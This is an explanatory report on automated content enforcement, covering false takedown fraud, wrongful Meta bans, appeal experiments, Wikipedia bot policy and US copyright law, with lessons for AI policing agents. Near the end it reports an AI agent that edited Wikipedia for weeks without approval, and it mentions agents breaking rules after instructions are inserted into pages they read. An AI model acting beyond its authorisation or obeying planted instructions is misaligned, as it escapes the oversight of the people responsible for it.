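An operator can also create a better comparison than any of these studies had by randomly choosing whether to block or only flag each action that is easy to undo and scores close to the threshold. It could then track whether the agent commits fewer violations or finds another way to do the same thing, and whether its owner stays.

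## Case reports of gaming, false claims and wrongful bans

Court records and news reports describe in detail how someone can deliberately turn enforcement against others, and what happens to a person who can't get a mistaken ban reversed. Studies of outages, thresholds and policy changes don't show either, because they measure the average effect of enforcement on people. One case is enough to prove that a failure is possible, but collecting more doesn't show how common it is, because prosecutors, companies and journalists choose which cases to pursue.

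### Royalties on 50,000 songs

From 2017 until at least April 2021, Webster Batista and Jose Teran used YouTube's Content ID to collect royalties on music they didn't own. They looked for Latin American songs that nobody was earning money from on the platform and claimed them, as TorrentFreak's *U.S. Seeks 70-Month Prison Sentence for YouTube Content ID Scammer* reports. Their company, MediaMuv, had no direct access to Content ID. It went through an intermediary that did, and the men sometimes backed up their claims with forged documents supposedly from the artists, according to TorrentFreak's *U.S. Indicts Two Men* (2021).

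Teran admitted that he and Batista had falsely claimed more than 50,000 songs. *MediaMuv L.L.C. Principal Guilty of Stealing Millions in Music Royalties* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Arizona, 2023) reports that they took about $23.4 million and that Teran was sentenced to 70 months in prison. Batista received 46 months. Hundreds of artists came forward after the prosecution, and TorrentFreak's *YouTube Copyright ID Scammers Must Pay Artists $3.3m Restitution* reports that the court ordered the men to repay $3.3 million, about a seventh of what they had taken.

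The small amount each song earned may help explain why the fraud lasted about four years. The average was about $470 per song, or a little over $100 a year, and an artist who had never earned anything from YouTube wouldn't have noticed a drop in income. The artist may not have known about the claim either, because Content ID notifies the uploader, who may be a fan with no rights in the song. Such a fan can't tell a false owner from the real one and has little reason to dispute the claim.

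YouTube restricts access to Content ID partly to prevent abuse, but MediaMuv in effect relied on the intermediary's good standing. A policing agent that accepts reports only from approved companies would have the same weakness if those companies passed on reports from unvetted clients. TorrentFreak's *‘Lead’ YouTube Content ID Scammer Sentenced to 46 Months in Prison* notes that nobody knows how often this happens on YouTube.

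### Extortion by takedown notice

Stealing royalties through Content ID took forged papers and an intermediary, but sending a takedown notice takes only a web form. In *YouTube v. Brady* (2019), YouTube accused Christopher Brady of using the form to extort money from people who made videos about the game Minecraft.

YouTube alleged that in January 2019 Brady sent notices under false names against two videos on each of two channels. YouTube removed the videos and gave both channels strikes. It generally closes an account after the third strike. One owner then received an anonymous message offering to cancel his two strikes for $150 through PayPal or $75 in bitcoin, and threatening a third if he didn't pay. The other owner received a demand for $300, or $200 in bitcoin.

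YouTube found out only when the two owners described their experiences in public. It then restored the videos and removed the strikes. Five months later, according to YouTube, Brady sent four more notices against a third channel. Its owner replied with a counter-notice, which had to include his home address, and YouTube forwarded it to the sender of the original notices. Six days after filing it, the owner announced that someone had made a hoax emergency call to send armed police to his home. YouTube alleged that Brady appeared to have used the address for the hoax.

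Brady settled in October 2019. He admitted sending dozens of false notices, apologised and agreed to pay $25,000, which YouTube planned to donate to a non-profit, according to Tubefilter (2019). No court ruled on the allegation about the emergency call. Whoever made that call, uploaders are still at risk because they can contest a notice only by giving personal details to the person who sent it.

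YouTube traced at least 15 online identities to Brady, so closing one of them would have achieved little.

### Notices against rival T-shirt shops

In November 2023, Google sued two men in Vietnam, accusing them of using false takedown notices to remove competitors' pages from its search results. Google alleged in *Google LLC v. Nguyen Van Duc* (2023) that over several years they had opened at least 65 accounts and targeted more than 117,000 web addresses, many of them pages selling T-shirts. It suspected that their notices against another half a million addresses were also false.

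Many of the notices were crude. The senders claimed to represent Amazon, Elon Musk and Taylor Swift, and sometimes gave "TESTTT" or "this is funny game" as their company name. Google's system still temporarily removed a significant number of the pages. According to Google, one retailer with more than 35,000 targeted web addresses lost over $5 million in revenue during the 2022 holiday season.

False notices on this scale would barely change Google's overall error rate, and an error rate for each account might not have exposed people who used 65 accounts. But an operator that counted the pages it had removed from each retailer might have noticed 35,000 requests against one shop.

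The two men never appeared in court, so nobody contested Google's evidence. TorrentFreak's *Google Requests Default Judgment Against DMCA Scammers* reports that Google asked the court to end the abuse but did not seek money. In *Google LLC v. Nguyen et al* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California permanently barred them from sending false notices or opening Google accounts. The order may be hard to enforce against people abroad who use false names. Techdirt's *Vietnamese Duo Hit With Injunction After 117,000 Bogus DMCA Claims* (2024) criticizes the legal penalty for false notices as ineffective.

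Some disputed notices come from people who use their own names. In *Underwood v. Coallier* (2025), a man who had posted videos of Shakespeare performances on YouTube sued over takedown notices against them. He alleged that the sender had registered a copyright in 2012 for what the sender called "translations" of the plays. The dispute was about what the copyright covered, so checking the sender's identity would not have settled it.

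### How many requests YouTube considers abusive

YouTube reported that over 8% of the videos people asked it to remove through its public form in the first half of 2021 were targets of probable false ownership claims. The figure was 6% in late 2023. For tools with restricted access, it was 0.2% or lower in 2021.

YouTube says some people who abuse its copyright tools impersonate a company or celebrity, some attack competitors, and some try to remove criticism. Others, called "backdaters", pretend to have made a video first, as Brady allegedly did when he sent links to other copies as proof. YouTube closes tens of thousands of accounts a year for such abuse.

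Like Google's refusals, the 8% includes only the abuse that reviewers recognised. Counts of detected abuse can't measure the share of abusive requests that succeed, which is the figure that matters most to an uploader.

Restricted tools may attract less abuse because YouTube has already screened their users and because those users have more to lose. YouTube can revoke a company's access for abuse, but someone barred from the public form can return under another name.

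### False reports in bulk

Social networks let users report one another, and some people organise or sell false reports. In December 2021, Meta removed a network in Vietnam that had tried to silence activists and other critics of the government, in some cases by sending thousands of complaints about them. Earlier that year, the news site Motherboard found sellers who offered to get an Instagram account banned for as little as $60, though their advertisements don't prove that the service worked.

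Instagram tells users that the number of reports doesn't decide whether it removes something. But many reports can still help an attacker if each one starts a new review. If every review has a 1% chance of wrongly removing a permitted post, and the errors are independent, 100 reports raise the chance of removal to 63%. An operator can take away most of this advantage by treating all reports about the same action as one case and reopening it only when someone supplies new evidence.

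Other people try to avoid enforcement by rewording a post or altering a file so that the software no longer recognises it. Operators can respond by accepting looser matches, but this also catches more innocent material. Successful evasion doesn't appear in an operator's figures, so it is hard to tell how common it is.

### The Instagram and Facebook bans

In 2025, tens of thousands of people complained that Meta had wrongly banned them from Instagram or Facebook. More than 500 contacted the BBC, which describes several cases in *Angry, confused and worried about police*. Meta had often accused people of breaking its rules on child sexual exploitation without telling them which post it meant. One 21-year-old woman guessed that the cause was a photograph of herself and a friend of the same age in bikini tops. The television station WRTV obtained similar complaints that users had sent to the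 US Federal Trade Commission and reported on them in *Columbus teacher wrongfully accused by Meta of child exploitation*.

Meta acknowledged a fault that had affected Facebook Groups but denied a wider problem. It often reversed bans when the BBC asked about them, so at least some complaints were justified. But Meta could have been right about most bans and still drawn thousands of justified complaints. In July 2025, it said it had removed 635,000 accounts over sexualised comments and images relating to children. A 1% error rate would mean 6,350 wrongful removals, and a 5% rate nearly 32,000. Some people who complained had presumably broken the rules, and some who were wrongly banned may have been too ashamed of the accusation to complain.

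In March 2026, Meta told Camille Hanson that it would delete the accounts she and her husband used for an English-teaching business with nearly a million followers. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta accused the couple of fraud and deception and rejected Hanson's appeal a week later. By July, more than 60,000 people had signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a person review appeals.

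Meta replied that older tools had banned those accounts, and that its new AI tools made 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and caught 10% more violations. Wallace reports that by June, language models had taken over about half of the review requests that people used to handle. A 13% reduction in mistakes is modest. If human reviewers got 100 of every 1,000 cases wrong, the new tools would still get 87 wrong, and the error rate for bans could be higher than the average over all decisions.

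### Why the bans were hard to undo

Meta can disable an account after a single post that it considers child sexual exploitation, so the user may get no warning. If the standard of evidence depends on the harm each kind of error does, the great harm of missing a real case justifies acting on weaker evidence. But falsely accusing someone of this offence also does far more harm than deleting an ordinary post.

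In *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), its first decision on a disabled account, the Oversight Board upheld Meta's ban because the user had threatened a journalist with violence. But the Board had concerns about how fairly Meta disables accounts in general, and it criticised the lack of intermediate steps, such as hiding a suspicious post at once and deciding about the account later. Instagram can stop a user from broadcasting live or disable the account permanently, but it doesn't temporarily suspend accounts for breaking its content rules.

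One ban can also spread to a person's other accounts. A man in Aberdeen appealed on the day Meta suspended him from Instagram, and then lost his Facebook and Messenger accounts. Linking accounts is sensible when a real offender has several, as the man who threatened the journalist did, but it can also extend a wrong decision to a person's other accounts. More than 750 people sent comments to the Oversight Board. Some had opened a new account to pay for customer support, and some said that Meta then disabled the new account for evading the ban.

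Hackers caused some of the violations. Athenia Rodney, who runs the group JuneteenthNY, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers took them over. A reviewer who only rechecked the posts on a hacked account could reasonably uphold the ban, so for an appeal to be useful, the reviewer must also consider who controlled the account. The same applies when an AI agent breaks a rule because someone stole its password or inserted instructions into a page it reads.

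Many of the Board's commenters said that they couldn't appeal, or that their appeals seemed to get automatic replies. Hanson learned from her rejection that she could not request another review. But human reviewers can also make mistakes. The BBC understands that a human moderator checked the ban of one former teacher, whom it calls Ryan, and upheld it. Meta restored his account about a month later with an apology, then banned him again within hours of the BBC's questions. Meta hasn't explained the second ban. The correction may never have reached the system that had flagged him. If so, the next automatic check could undo any successful appeal.

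Several users got Meta to act only by going around the normal process. Rodney sent identity documents, complained to a regulator and wrote to Meta employees, but recovered her accounts only after *The New York Times* took up her case. The journalist in the Board's decision also had to ask people she knew at Meta before the company acted on the threats against her. Meta was slow to correct both the missed violation and the wrongful bans because the ordinary channels didn't bring the cases to anyone who would examine them properly.

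### A ban set off by an AI tool

Instagram suspended the No Kings coalition's account on 17 October 2026, during a national day of action. The account was offline for about 90 minutes, and the group couldn't post again until after 5 p.m., more than three and a half hours after the suspension began. Meta first blamed a high rate of posting, sharing or commenting. The group replied that it had posted only a handful of times in the previous 24 hours (Legum, 2026, *Meta shuts down "No Kings" account during major anti-Trump protest*).

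The next day Meta said instead that a tool using Anthropic's AI model Claude had been reading profiles, posts and hashtags in bursts at about four times the normal rate, and that a security system had misclassified this as hostile bot traffic. Bloomberg's *Meta Says Claude AI Tool Triggered No Kings Instagram Suspension* (2026) adds that an automated review identified the error about an hour later. Automated appeals can therefore work quickly, at least for a prominent account.

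If Meta's second explanation is right, enforcement software punished an account for an AI agent's behaviour. Such agents normally read quickly, so speed is a poor sign of bad intent. Slowing the agent down would have protected Instagram without cutting a protest group off from its followers. A policing agent trained on human behaviour could make the same mistake about any agent that works faster than a person.

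Critics suspect political bias rather than error. Legum lists other suspensions of groups opposed to President Trump or his allies. Stroebele Romero (2026), in *Metas Willkür unterworfen*, reports that critics accuse Meta of censorship because the bans often affect queer and progressive accounts. In September 2026, Meta restored the accounts of several LGBTQ+ venues and publications after unexplained suspensions (Wells, 2026, *Meta restores LGBTQ+ Instagram accounts after unexplained suspensions*).

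These cases can't establish bias without a comparison with similar accounts on the other side. In Brazil, President Lula's campaign accused Meta of favouring his opponent Flávio Bolsonaro, and Bolsonaro's campaign later complained of unfair treatment too. A classifier that misreads posts about minorities, or hostile users who send false reports, could produce the same pattern as deliberate censorship. Meta could help outsiders tell these causes apart by publishing what triggered each ban. But Wallace reports that prosecutors told Brazil's electoral court that Meta had not fully explained how its AI tool treated content about each candidate.

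### Cheap reports and early penalties

The false takedown notices worked because they took minutes to send, the senders risked little, nobody verified the senders' identities, and the penalty came before any real check. MediaMuv needed more preparation, but YouTube also paid it long before anyone established who owned the songs. The account bans didn't always begin with a report, but users were also penalized first and then had to prove the ban was a mistake.

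The operator could discourage false reports by, for example, requiring a deposit that the reporter loses if the report is false, but this would also deter people with genuine complaints, such as the journalist, who already had trouble getting Meta to act. Requiring a real name could expose her to the man who was threatening her. The operator could instead verify her identity without passing it on, which would also have protected the YouTuber who had to reveal his address.

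A better approach is to keep reports easy to file but limit what an unverified report can do. On a marketplace for AI agents, a report from an unknown sender could lead the policing agent to inspect the accused agent's records or briefly delay a payment. A permanent ban would require evidence that the policing agent had checked for itself. Senders whose reports proved accurate could gain the power to trigger faster action, but only if their record was tied to a verified owner. Otherwise, someone could earn trust with one account and open 64 more to file false reports.

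Operators should treat payments similarly. If YouTube had held new claimants' royalties for a year, it could have returned part of MediaMuv's income to the artists. Honest newcomers would also have had to wait, so an operator might shorten the delay for anyone who could prove ownership in advance.

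## Experiments and interviews on appeals and explanations

An appeal can correct a single wrong decision, help the operator fix the system that made it, or make a decision easier to accept. These don't always happen together. When Meta restored the former teacher Ryan's account and then banned him again, it had corrected the first decision but apparently not whatever had flagged him. TSPA's *User Appeals*, a guide from an association of moderation professionals, puts correcting mistakes first, and the experimental evidence is also strongest for that purpose.

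### A takedown game with mazes

It is hard to tell whether appeals make decisions more accurate on a real website, because nobody knows the right answer to every case. *Using experimental evidence to improve delegated enforcement* (Fiala and Husovec, 2022) therefore used mazes, whose correct answers are known. In the experiment, 148 students at Tilburg University played in pairs, one as a website host who had received a complaint and the other as the creator of the work. The host had 15 seconds to decide whether a maze had a solution. "Yes" stood for taking the work down and "no" for leaving it up, and each was correct half the time. The creator had 30 seconds to study the same maze, because creators usually know their own work better. The students heard only about mazes and players A and B.

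Both players started each round with 10 tokens. A takedown cost the creator 4 tokens, whether or not it was right, and cost the host nothing. But each work the host wrongly left up added ten percentage points to the risk of losing all earnings from that set of five rounds. The creator could object by paying 2 tokens for a counter-notice, which had a 25% chance of reaching the host, who could then reconsider.

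Under these rules, an unsure host should always take the work down. The creator should never object, since a 25% chance of recovering 4 tokens is worth only one token and the objection costs two. The students came fairly close to this. In the last 15 rounds, hosts got 42% of their first decisions wrong, and 72% of those mistakes were takedowns. Creators contested 12% of takedowns. Seven of their objections reached a host, and one changed the outcome.

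Real hosts have behaved similarly. Fiala and Husovec describe a 2004 test in which a researcher put an 1871 Dutch text online and sent false copyright complaints about it to ten providers. Seven removed or blocked it, although the website said the copyright had expired.

For the last 15 rounds, about half of the students played under an additional rule that let a creator whose objection had failed pay 5 tokens to complain to an outside body. The researchers programmed this body to always decide correctly. If the creator won, the host had to reverse the decision and pay the creator 8 tokens. A creator ended the round with 11 tokens after winning a complaint, 6 after accepting the takedown, and a loss of 1 after losing a complaint. Complaining was therefore worthwhile only for a creator who was at least 58% sure of being right.

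| Last 15 rounds | No outside body | Outside body |
|---|---|---|
| First decisions that wrongly took work down | 30% | 19% |
| First decisions that wrongly left work up | 12% | 18% |
| Takedowns that the creator contested | 12% | 44% |
| Correct final outcomes | 58% | 75% |
| Host's average tokens per round | 9.4 | 8.2 |
| Creator's average tokens per round | 7.2 | 8.2 |

Most of the improvement came from creators using the outside body. About one decision in six reached it, and creators won 58 of their 90 complaints. The prospect of paying for mistakes made hosts more accurate on easy mazes, where 74% of their first decisions were correct, compared with 61% otherwise. It made no difference on difficult mazes. A penalty can make an operator take more care, but it doesn't help with cases that the operator can't judge in the time available.

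Most of the remaining mistakes were probably works wrongly left up. Creators had little reason to contest those, and the game had no rights holders to contest them. If only the accused can appeal, appeals will correct over-enforcement but not missed violations.

The experiment assumed that the outside body never errs, but if it had decided one complaint in ten wrongly and nobody had behaved differently, correct outcomes would have fallen only from 75% to about 73%. A bigger problem is that the students who got the outside body had already reached 70% in their first 15 rounds without it, so their improvement was small and not statistically significant. But the later mazes seem to have been harder. In a separate survey, most people could solve seven of the first 15 and only three of the last 15. The other group faced the same later mazes, so it is the fairer comparison. Fiala and Husovec conclude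 that hosts learned to make more mistakes over time, but the harder mazes may be the reason instead.

### Why people with good grounds stay silent

Fiala and Husovec suggest four reasons why real creators so rarely complain. The work may not be worth the trouble, or creators may assume that the host and whoever complained about their work know the law better than they do. They may expect the host to reject their complaint whatever they say. They may also fear retaliation, such as the host quietly showing their posts to fewer people.

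The game tested only one reason for not contesting a takedown, the expectation of refusal. That reason seems to be powerful, since creators contested takedowns almost four times as often once they had a real chance of winning. The expectation is often realistic outside the laboratory. Hosts told Urban and colleagues in interviews that fear of liability might lead them to remove too much, and a host with that fear has little reason to restore anything.

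But the students risked only a few euros, whereas YouTube creators may fear losing their channels or revealing their address to the complainant. Someone whose work is restored may also face a claim for damages if it turns out to infringe. Some people never weigh these risks, because the host doesn't tell them about the removal, as happened with some of the complaints in the 2004 test.

Fear may also affect some groups more than others. For *Privacy and Legal Automation*, Penney (2019) surveyed a nationally representative sample of over 1,000 people and examined 500 Google blogs and 500 Twitter accounts that had received takedown notices. He concluded that notices may discourage people from a range of lawful online activities, and that women and poorer people are probably affected most. Telling people about their legal rights could reduce the effect. Penney explains in Osgoode Hall Law School's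 *Lumen Researcher Interview Series* that the survey asked about hypothetical situations similar to receiving a notice. People may react differently to a real one.

If he is right, an operator that learns about mistakes only from appeals will hear mostly from confident people and may fix their problems first. Stating the right to appeal, the deadline and the possible consequences in the notice is an easy way to reach some of the less confident people.

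### A form that removed 70% of appeals

Operators worry about the opposite problem, too many appeals with little substance. For *AppealMod*, Atreja, Im and colleagues (2023) worked with the volunteer moderators of r/pics, a Reddit picture-sharing community with over 29 million members. Banned users could appeal by sending a short message, but the moderators spent considerable time investigating each appeal and received a good deal of abuse.

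The researchers built a bot that replied to each appeal with a link to a form. On the form, people had to explain what they had done and why, say what they would do differently, name the rule they had broken, and pick out the acceptable comments from a list of five. The moderators saw an appeal only after its author had finished the form, which took about five minutes.

For four months in 2022, the researchers randomly assigned people who appealed to the form or to the usual process.

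| | Usual process | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals | 438 | 442 |
| Appeals that moderators saw | 438 | 131 |
| Appeals that moderators answered | 263 | 105 |
| Abusive appeals that moderators saw | 58 | 5 |
| Successful appeals | 48 | 42 |

The form saved the moderators a lot of work, and most of the people who gave up had weak or abusive appeals. Atreja and colleagues conclude that moderators granted about as many appeals as before. But the numbers are too small to rule out harm, since they are compatible with anything from half as many successful appeals to about a quarter more. People who found it hard to write in English may also have given up, but the researchers didn't collect the information needed to check.

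A successful appeal on r/pics didn't always mean that the ban had been a mistake. The moderators sometimes found that they had missed a joke or some context, but they also reinstated people who understood the rules and promised to follow them. Nobody reinstated during the experiment was banned again. Letting people return if they promise to follow the rules is a useful purpose for appeals, but it makes the success rate an even worse measure of how often bans are mistaken.

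### Appeals, explanations and a sense of fairness

Appeals that leave a decision unchanged might still be worthwhile if they led people to accept it. Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020), in *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants*, tested this in a large online experiment that compared several forms of appeal with no appeal. Participants rated how fair, accountable and trustworthy they found an automated moderation decision, and how much control they felt they had. None of the forms of appeal improved any of these ratings.

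Besides disputing the decision, some people used their written appeals to object to moderation itself, the use of software, or inconsistency across the platform, and many asked for a human reviewer. Improving the appeal form can't resolve most of these objections.

The experiment doesn't rule out that appeals can increase trust, because the cases were hypothetical and no appeal could change the outcome. People would be unlikely to feel more in control after using a procedure that always refused them. *Contestability For Content Moderation* (Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) cites an earlier study of software that divided goods among people, in which being able to contest the result made it seem fairer. Together, these findings suggest that an appeal button does little for an operator's reputation unless appeals can succeed.

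Explanations may make removals seem fairer and later removals less likely. *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?* (Jhaver, Appling and colleagues, 2019) surveyed Reddit users whose posts had been removed. Those who had received an explanation or read the community's rules were more likely to think the removal was fair and to say they would post again. *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert, 2019) analyzed 32 million posts and found that people who got an explanation had lower odds of later removals. Explanations from people had no clear advantage over explanations from bots.

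Explanations may also affect onlookers. In *Bystanders of Online Moderation*, Jhaver, Rathi and Saha (2023) studied two large Reddit communities and found that users who saw explanations given to others became more active than similar users who hadn't seen any. This is good for a community, but it isn't evidence that onlookers learned the rules.

None of these studies assigned explanations at random. Moderators may choose to explain a removal when the person seems likely to listen, and such a person would probably have behaved better anyway. Survey respondents who thought a removal was fair may also be more likely to remember the explanation.

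It is less clear whether tone matters. *Who, Why, and How* (2026), an observational study of 11.8 million moderation events on Reddit, estimates 16 contrasts in style, such as polite against detached wording, for removals over the quality of a post, and none is statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Getting people to read the message may be a bigger problem. In the trial run of the Reddit appeal form, 11 of the 34 people who finished it wrote that they didn't know why they had been banned, although the ban message had told them. The researchers then required people to copy the reason into the form.

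### From a repaired case to a corrected system

When Facebook required people to use their real names, its software repeatedly suspended Native Americans with surnames such as Lone Hill and Brown Eyes. Vaccaro and colleagues recount that Lance Brown Eyes got his name back, but the software kept suspending others. Many users appealed, but Facebook changed the process only after they went to the press. Anyone at Facebook who had read the successful appeals together would have noticed the pattern in the surnames.

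Simply counting successful appeals can also show that a system is failing. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), a theoretical paper from Meta, shows that the number of successful appeals sets a minimum for the number of wrongful removals. Suppose an operator promises that at most 3% of its removals will be wrong, then removes a million posts and reverses 47,000 of those removals on appeal. At least 4.7% were wrong, so the operator has broken its promise. This holds even if the people who appealed were unusual, because wrongful removals that nobody contested can only raise the total. The operator can also detect the failure before the last appeal is decided, since the count passes the 3% limit of 30,000 when 64% of the reversals are in.

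The reversals have to be admissions of error about that same million posts. A reinstatement out of forgiveness, as on r/pics, doesn't count, and neither does a Content ID claim that lapsed because the claimant never replied. The conclusion in the example would fail only if more than 36% of the reversals didn't count.

This check can reveal problems but can't rule them out, because a low count may just mean that few people appealed or that reviewers rejected good appeals. Agarwal and colleagues also haven't tried the method on real data. The case that appeals can correct a system therefore rests on sound logic and a few stories, whereas an experiment supports using them to repair single decisions.

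### When the appellant is an agent

None of these experiments involved appeals by AI agents, so any lesson for agents is an inference. Agents lack most of the reasons people have for not appealing. An agent can look up the rules, attach a record of the permission it was given, and file an appeal in seconds with almost no effort.

Suppose a policing agent blocks 3,000 actions a day. If agents appealed as rarely as uploaders dispute Content ID claims, about 15 appeals would arrive each day. If every blocked agent appealed automatically, 3,000 would arrive. Reading those at five minutes each would take 250 hours, a full day's work for about 31 people. The actual number of appeals would depend mainly on how owners set up their agents.

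A form like the one on Reddit would do little to limit the number of appeals from agents. Atreja and colleagues assumed that spam bots couldn't complete it because a person had to fill it in, but a language model can now write a thoughtful apology immediately. Even when people wrote the appeals, one moderator expected the answers to become less useful once people worked out what moderators wanted to read. Agents should instead have to supply something the reviewer can check, such as the log entry showing that the owner gave permission.

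**Deposits.** An operator could ask for a deposit and return it if the appeal succeeds. Let V be the value of getting the block reversed, D the deposit and q the chance of winning. Appealing is worthwhile if q × V is greater than (1 − q) × D, which means

q > D / (V + D)

A $2 deposit deters only owners with less than a 17% chance of winning if reversing the block is worth $10 to them, but it deters everyone below 80% if the reversal is worth 50 cents. The deposit should therefore scale with the value of the blocked action. An operator that keeps lost deposits would profit from rejecting appeals, so the money should go elsewhere. The operator should also pay something when it loses, as the hosts did in the maze game. Even a fair deposit is harder on a small business than on a large one.

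**Limits per owner.** The operator could guarantee each owner, say, 20 human reviews a month and let them choose the cases. Owners would then have a reason to pick their strongest appeals, which is roughly what the form achieved on Reddit. The limit has to apply to owners, not accounts. It would need to be higher for a company with 10,000 agents than for a shop with one, at least for mistakes that affect each agent differently.

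If nearly every block leads to an appeal, the appeals are no longer a skewed sample, and reviewing 300 of the 3,000 at random would give the operator a fair estimate of the share of blocks that were wrong. But the other 2,700 appeals would get no answer. The operator could reduce this problem by grouping appeals by the rule applied and the kind of action blocked, then reviewing a few from each group. When a reviewer traces a wrong block to the policing agent's outdated list of permissions, the operator can correct the list and release every other action that the same error stopped, including those of owners who never appealed.

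## Rules that hold enforcement bots to account, and how they have worked

An operator that chooses to offer fair appeals can also withdraw them, unless a rule requires it to keep them. Three sets of rules have governed enforcement bots long enough to have a track record: the bot policy written by Wikipedia's editors, the takedown provisions of US copyright law, and the Digital Services Act (DSA), a European Union law that has applied in full since February 2024.

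| Question | Wikipedia | US copyright law | DSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves the bot? | A committee of volunteers, after a trial | Nobody | Nobody |
| Who answers for it? | A named operator | The sender of each notice | The platform, which regulators can fine |
| Who can stop it? | Any administrator | A court | Regulators and courts |
| Who reviews its errors? | The operator and other volunteers | The host, then a court if someone sues | The platform's staff, then an outside dispute body or a court |
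| What does a false accuser risk? | No set penalty, as the bot doesn't act on complaints | Damages, if the accuser knew the claim was false | A period in which the platform ignores the accuser's reports |

### Permission before enforcement on Wikipedia

Wikipedia's bot policy requires separate approval for each task before a bot may edit articles. The operator describes the task in public, other editors comment, and the Bot Approvals Group, a committee of volunteers, usually orders a short trial, during which the operator must review the bot's edits and repair any damage. The policy normally forbids unsupervised bots from making changes that depend on context, even spelling corrections, because nobody can foresee every false positive. It makes an exception for reverting vandalism at a "community-accepted false positive rate". Neither American nor European law requires the operator of an enforcement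 bot to agree on an error rate with the people the bot polices.

The bot's account counts as a second account of its operator, who must answer questions promptly. Operators can use pseudonyms, so they risk only their standing on Wikipedia. The policy sets stricter rules for bots that can do more damage. Only an administrator may run a bot with administrator powers, such as deleting pages, and that administrator must shut it down at the first sign of a fault. Some of ClueBot NG's safeguards are optional for ordinary bots, including its off switch and its compliance with a tag that exempts a page from bot edits.

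Editors could appeal a revert by ClueBot NG simply by repeating the edit, because the bot wouldn't revert them twice, but this was easy only for people who knew the rule. Wikipedia's *Bots/Requests for approval/ClueBot NG/Trial 2* (2010), which discusses the bot's November 2010 trial, includes a complaint from an unregistered editor whose edit the bot had reverted. The editor hadn't known that the revert could be undone, and feared that trying again would make the bot more suspicious. The editor also found the error-report process daunting and gave up on it. An operator replied that the first warning was friendlier and explained what to do, but that this editor had received a later, harsher one. The operators hadn't found a way to tell innocent editors about the rule without also telling vandals.

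The trial did lead the operators to reduce errors. They began with a false positive rate of 0.5%, soon halved it, and raised the threshold again after further complaints. One editor had calculated that at 0.25%, about one revert in 28, or 90 a day, would be wrong, and that most of the people affected would be newcomers. At the new threshold, the bot flagged none of the 963 constructive edits in its test set, and an operator put the false positive rate at about 0.1%. But the true rate could have been as high as about 0.3% and still plausibly produced no errors in 963 edits. Raising the threshold couldn't have increased false positives, but the test set was too small to show how much it reduced them.

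Two other disputes from the trial would probably recur with policing agents. The operators had intended the administrators' off switch for malfunctions, but someone used it because of the error rate and reversed the decision about a day later. A switch that works without the operator's consent is valuable, but it also lets one person decide for everyone how many mistakes are acceptable. In the second dispute, a critic wanted the bot to keep running without making real edits until it was more accurate. The operator objected that nobody would volunteer to check the decisions of a bot that did nothing, but a company testing a policing agent can pay people to check its decisions.

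The same critic pointed out that every error report about another Wikipedia tool, the edit filter, got an individual reply. ClueBot NG's three operators said they had no time to do this and sent reports about their bot to a queue for volunteers to classify. The bot was still approved, so the duty to answer questions was weaker in practice than it looks in the policy.

### Did Wikipedia's bots fight one another?

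*Even good bots fight* (Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues, 2017) reported that approved Wikipedia bots spent years undoing each other's edits, which a working approval process should prevent. The researchers counted reverts in 13 language editions from 2001 to 2010. On English Wikipedia, each bot reverted other bots an average of 105 times over the decade, while each human editor reverted other people an average of three times. Exchanges between bots also lasted longer than those between humans and went back and forth more evenly. The researchers blamed the lack of a formal way for bot owners to coordinate.

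In *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, Geiger and Halfaker repeated the analysis and looked at what the bots had been doing. In one case, editors renamed the article on relations between Japan and the United States, then changed the name back seven months later. After each change, a bot updated the pages that redirect readers to the article. The second bot restored the text that the first had replaced, which counts as a revert, but both bots had done their job correctly. About 94% of the 244,793 reverts between bots in English articles were similar maintenance of redirects or links between language editions.

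The two studies also measured retaliation differently. Tsvetkova and colleagues followed each pair of bots across the whole site, so two bots that tidied up after each other on different pages could look like opponents. Geiger and Halfaker counted exchanges on each page and found that 93.2% of reverts drew no response from the other bot. They identified only 1.39%, or about 3,400 reverts, as fights.

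Geiger and Halfaker have the better account, although both were long-standing Wikipedia editors and Halfaker worked for the Wikimedia Foundation. Tsvetkova and colleagues acknowledged that bots edit far more than people, that a smaller share of bots' edits are reverts, and that most of the disagreement concerned links between languages. But Geiger and Halfaker's figure of 1.39% may be too low, because they classified most reverts by the summaries that bots attach to their edits, and a faulty bot can attach a false one. In July 2016, a bug caused CyberBot II, which was supposed to repair references, to delete parts of them while its summaries still described the edits as rescues. Another bot restored the references, and the two reverted each other 396 times, including 41 times on one page in four days.

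The approval process examines each bot's task separately, so it can miss conflicts that appear only when two bots edit the same pages. Two approved bots spent two and a half years undoing each other's changes to links in lists of mathematics topics before anyone noticed. Their developers had no quarrel and fixed the problem once an editor raised it. An operator of several policing agents could check for such loops automatically and, for instance, pause both agents and alert a person once they have reversed each other twice on the same item.

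Stopping a faulty bot can also take time. In *Are Bots Ravaging Online Encyclopedias?*, Newcomb and Mangane examined four bots over three weeks in January 2019 and found no fights between them. But one, RonBot, wrongly marked many articles about American footballers as lacking a playing position. Editors reported it and asked for a block, and the operator seems to have begun repairs two or three days later. RonBot was later retired because its operator had died. A company that operates a bot can avoid depending on one person if it names someone to take over.

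Requiring approval also does not stop a bot whose operator never applies. In an account quoted by Gizmodo, the AI agent that editors blocked in March 2026 said it had been editing for weeks, accepted that it lacked approval and called the block fair. Reporters' Lab's *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* reports that editors have since tightened their guideline on text written by language models. Editors still have to recognise an unapproved agent before they can apply either rule to it.

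### American law and the sender's beliefs

US copyright law regulates notices, not the software that sends or processes them. A company can legally send a million automated notices without getting permission, testing its software or publishing an error rate. The law relies mostly on uploaders to correct errors by sending counter-notices, which few people do.

The main deterrent is section 512(f) of the copyright statute, which makes anyone who "knowingly materially misrepresents" an infringement liable for damages and legal costs. The best-known case began in 2007, when Universal Music had YouTube remove a 29-second home video of a toddler dancing to a Prince song. The mother, Stephanie Lenz, got the video restored and sued. In *Lenz v. Universal Music* (2015), a federal appeals court held that a company must consider fair use before it sends a notice. But the court held that a company isn't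 liable if it honestly believes the use isn't fair, even if that belief is unreasonable. The parties settled in 2018, 11 years after the removal.

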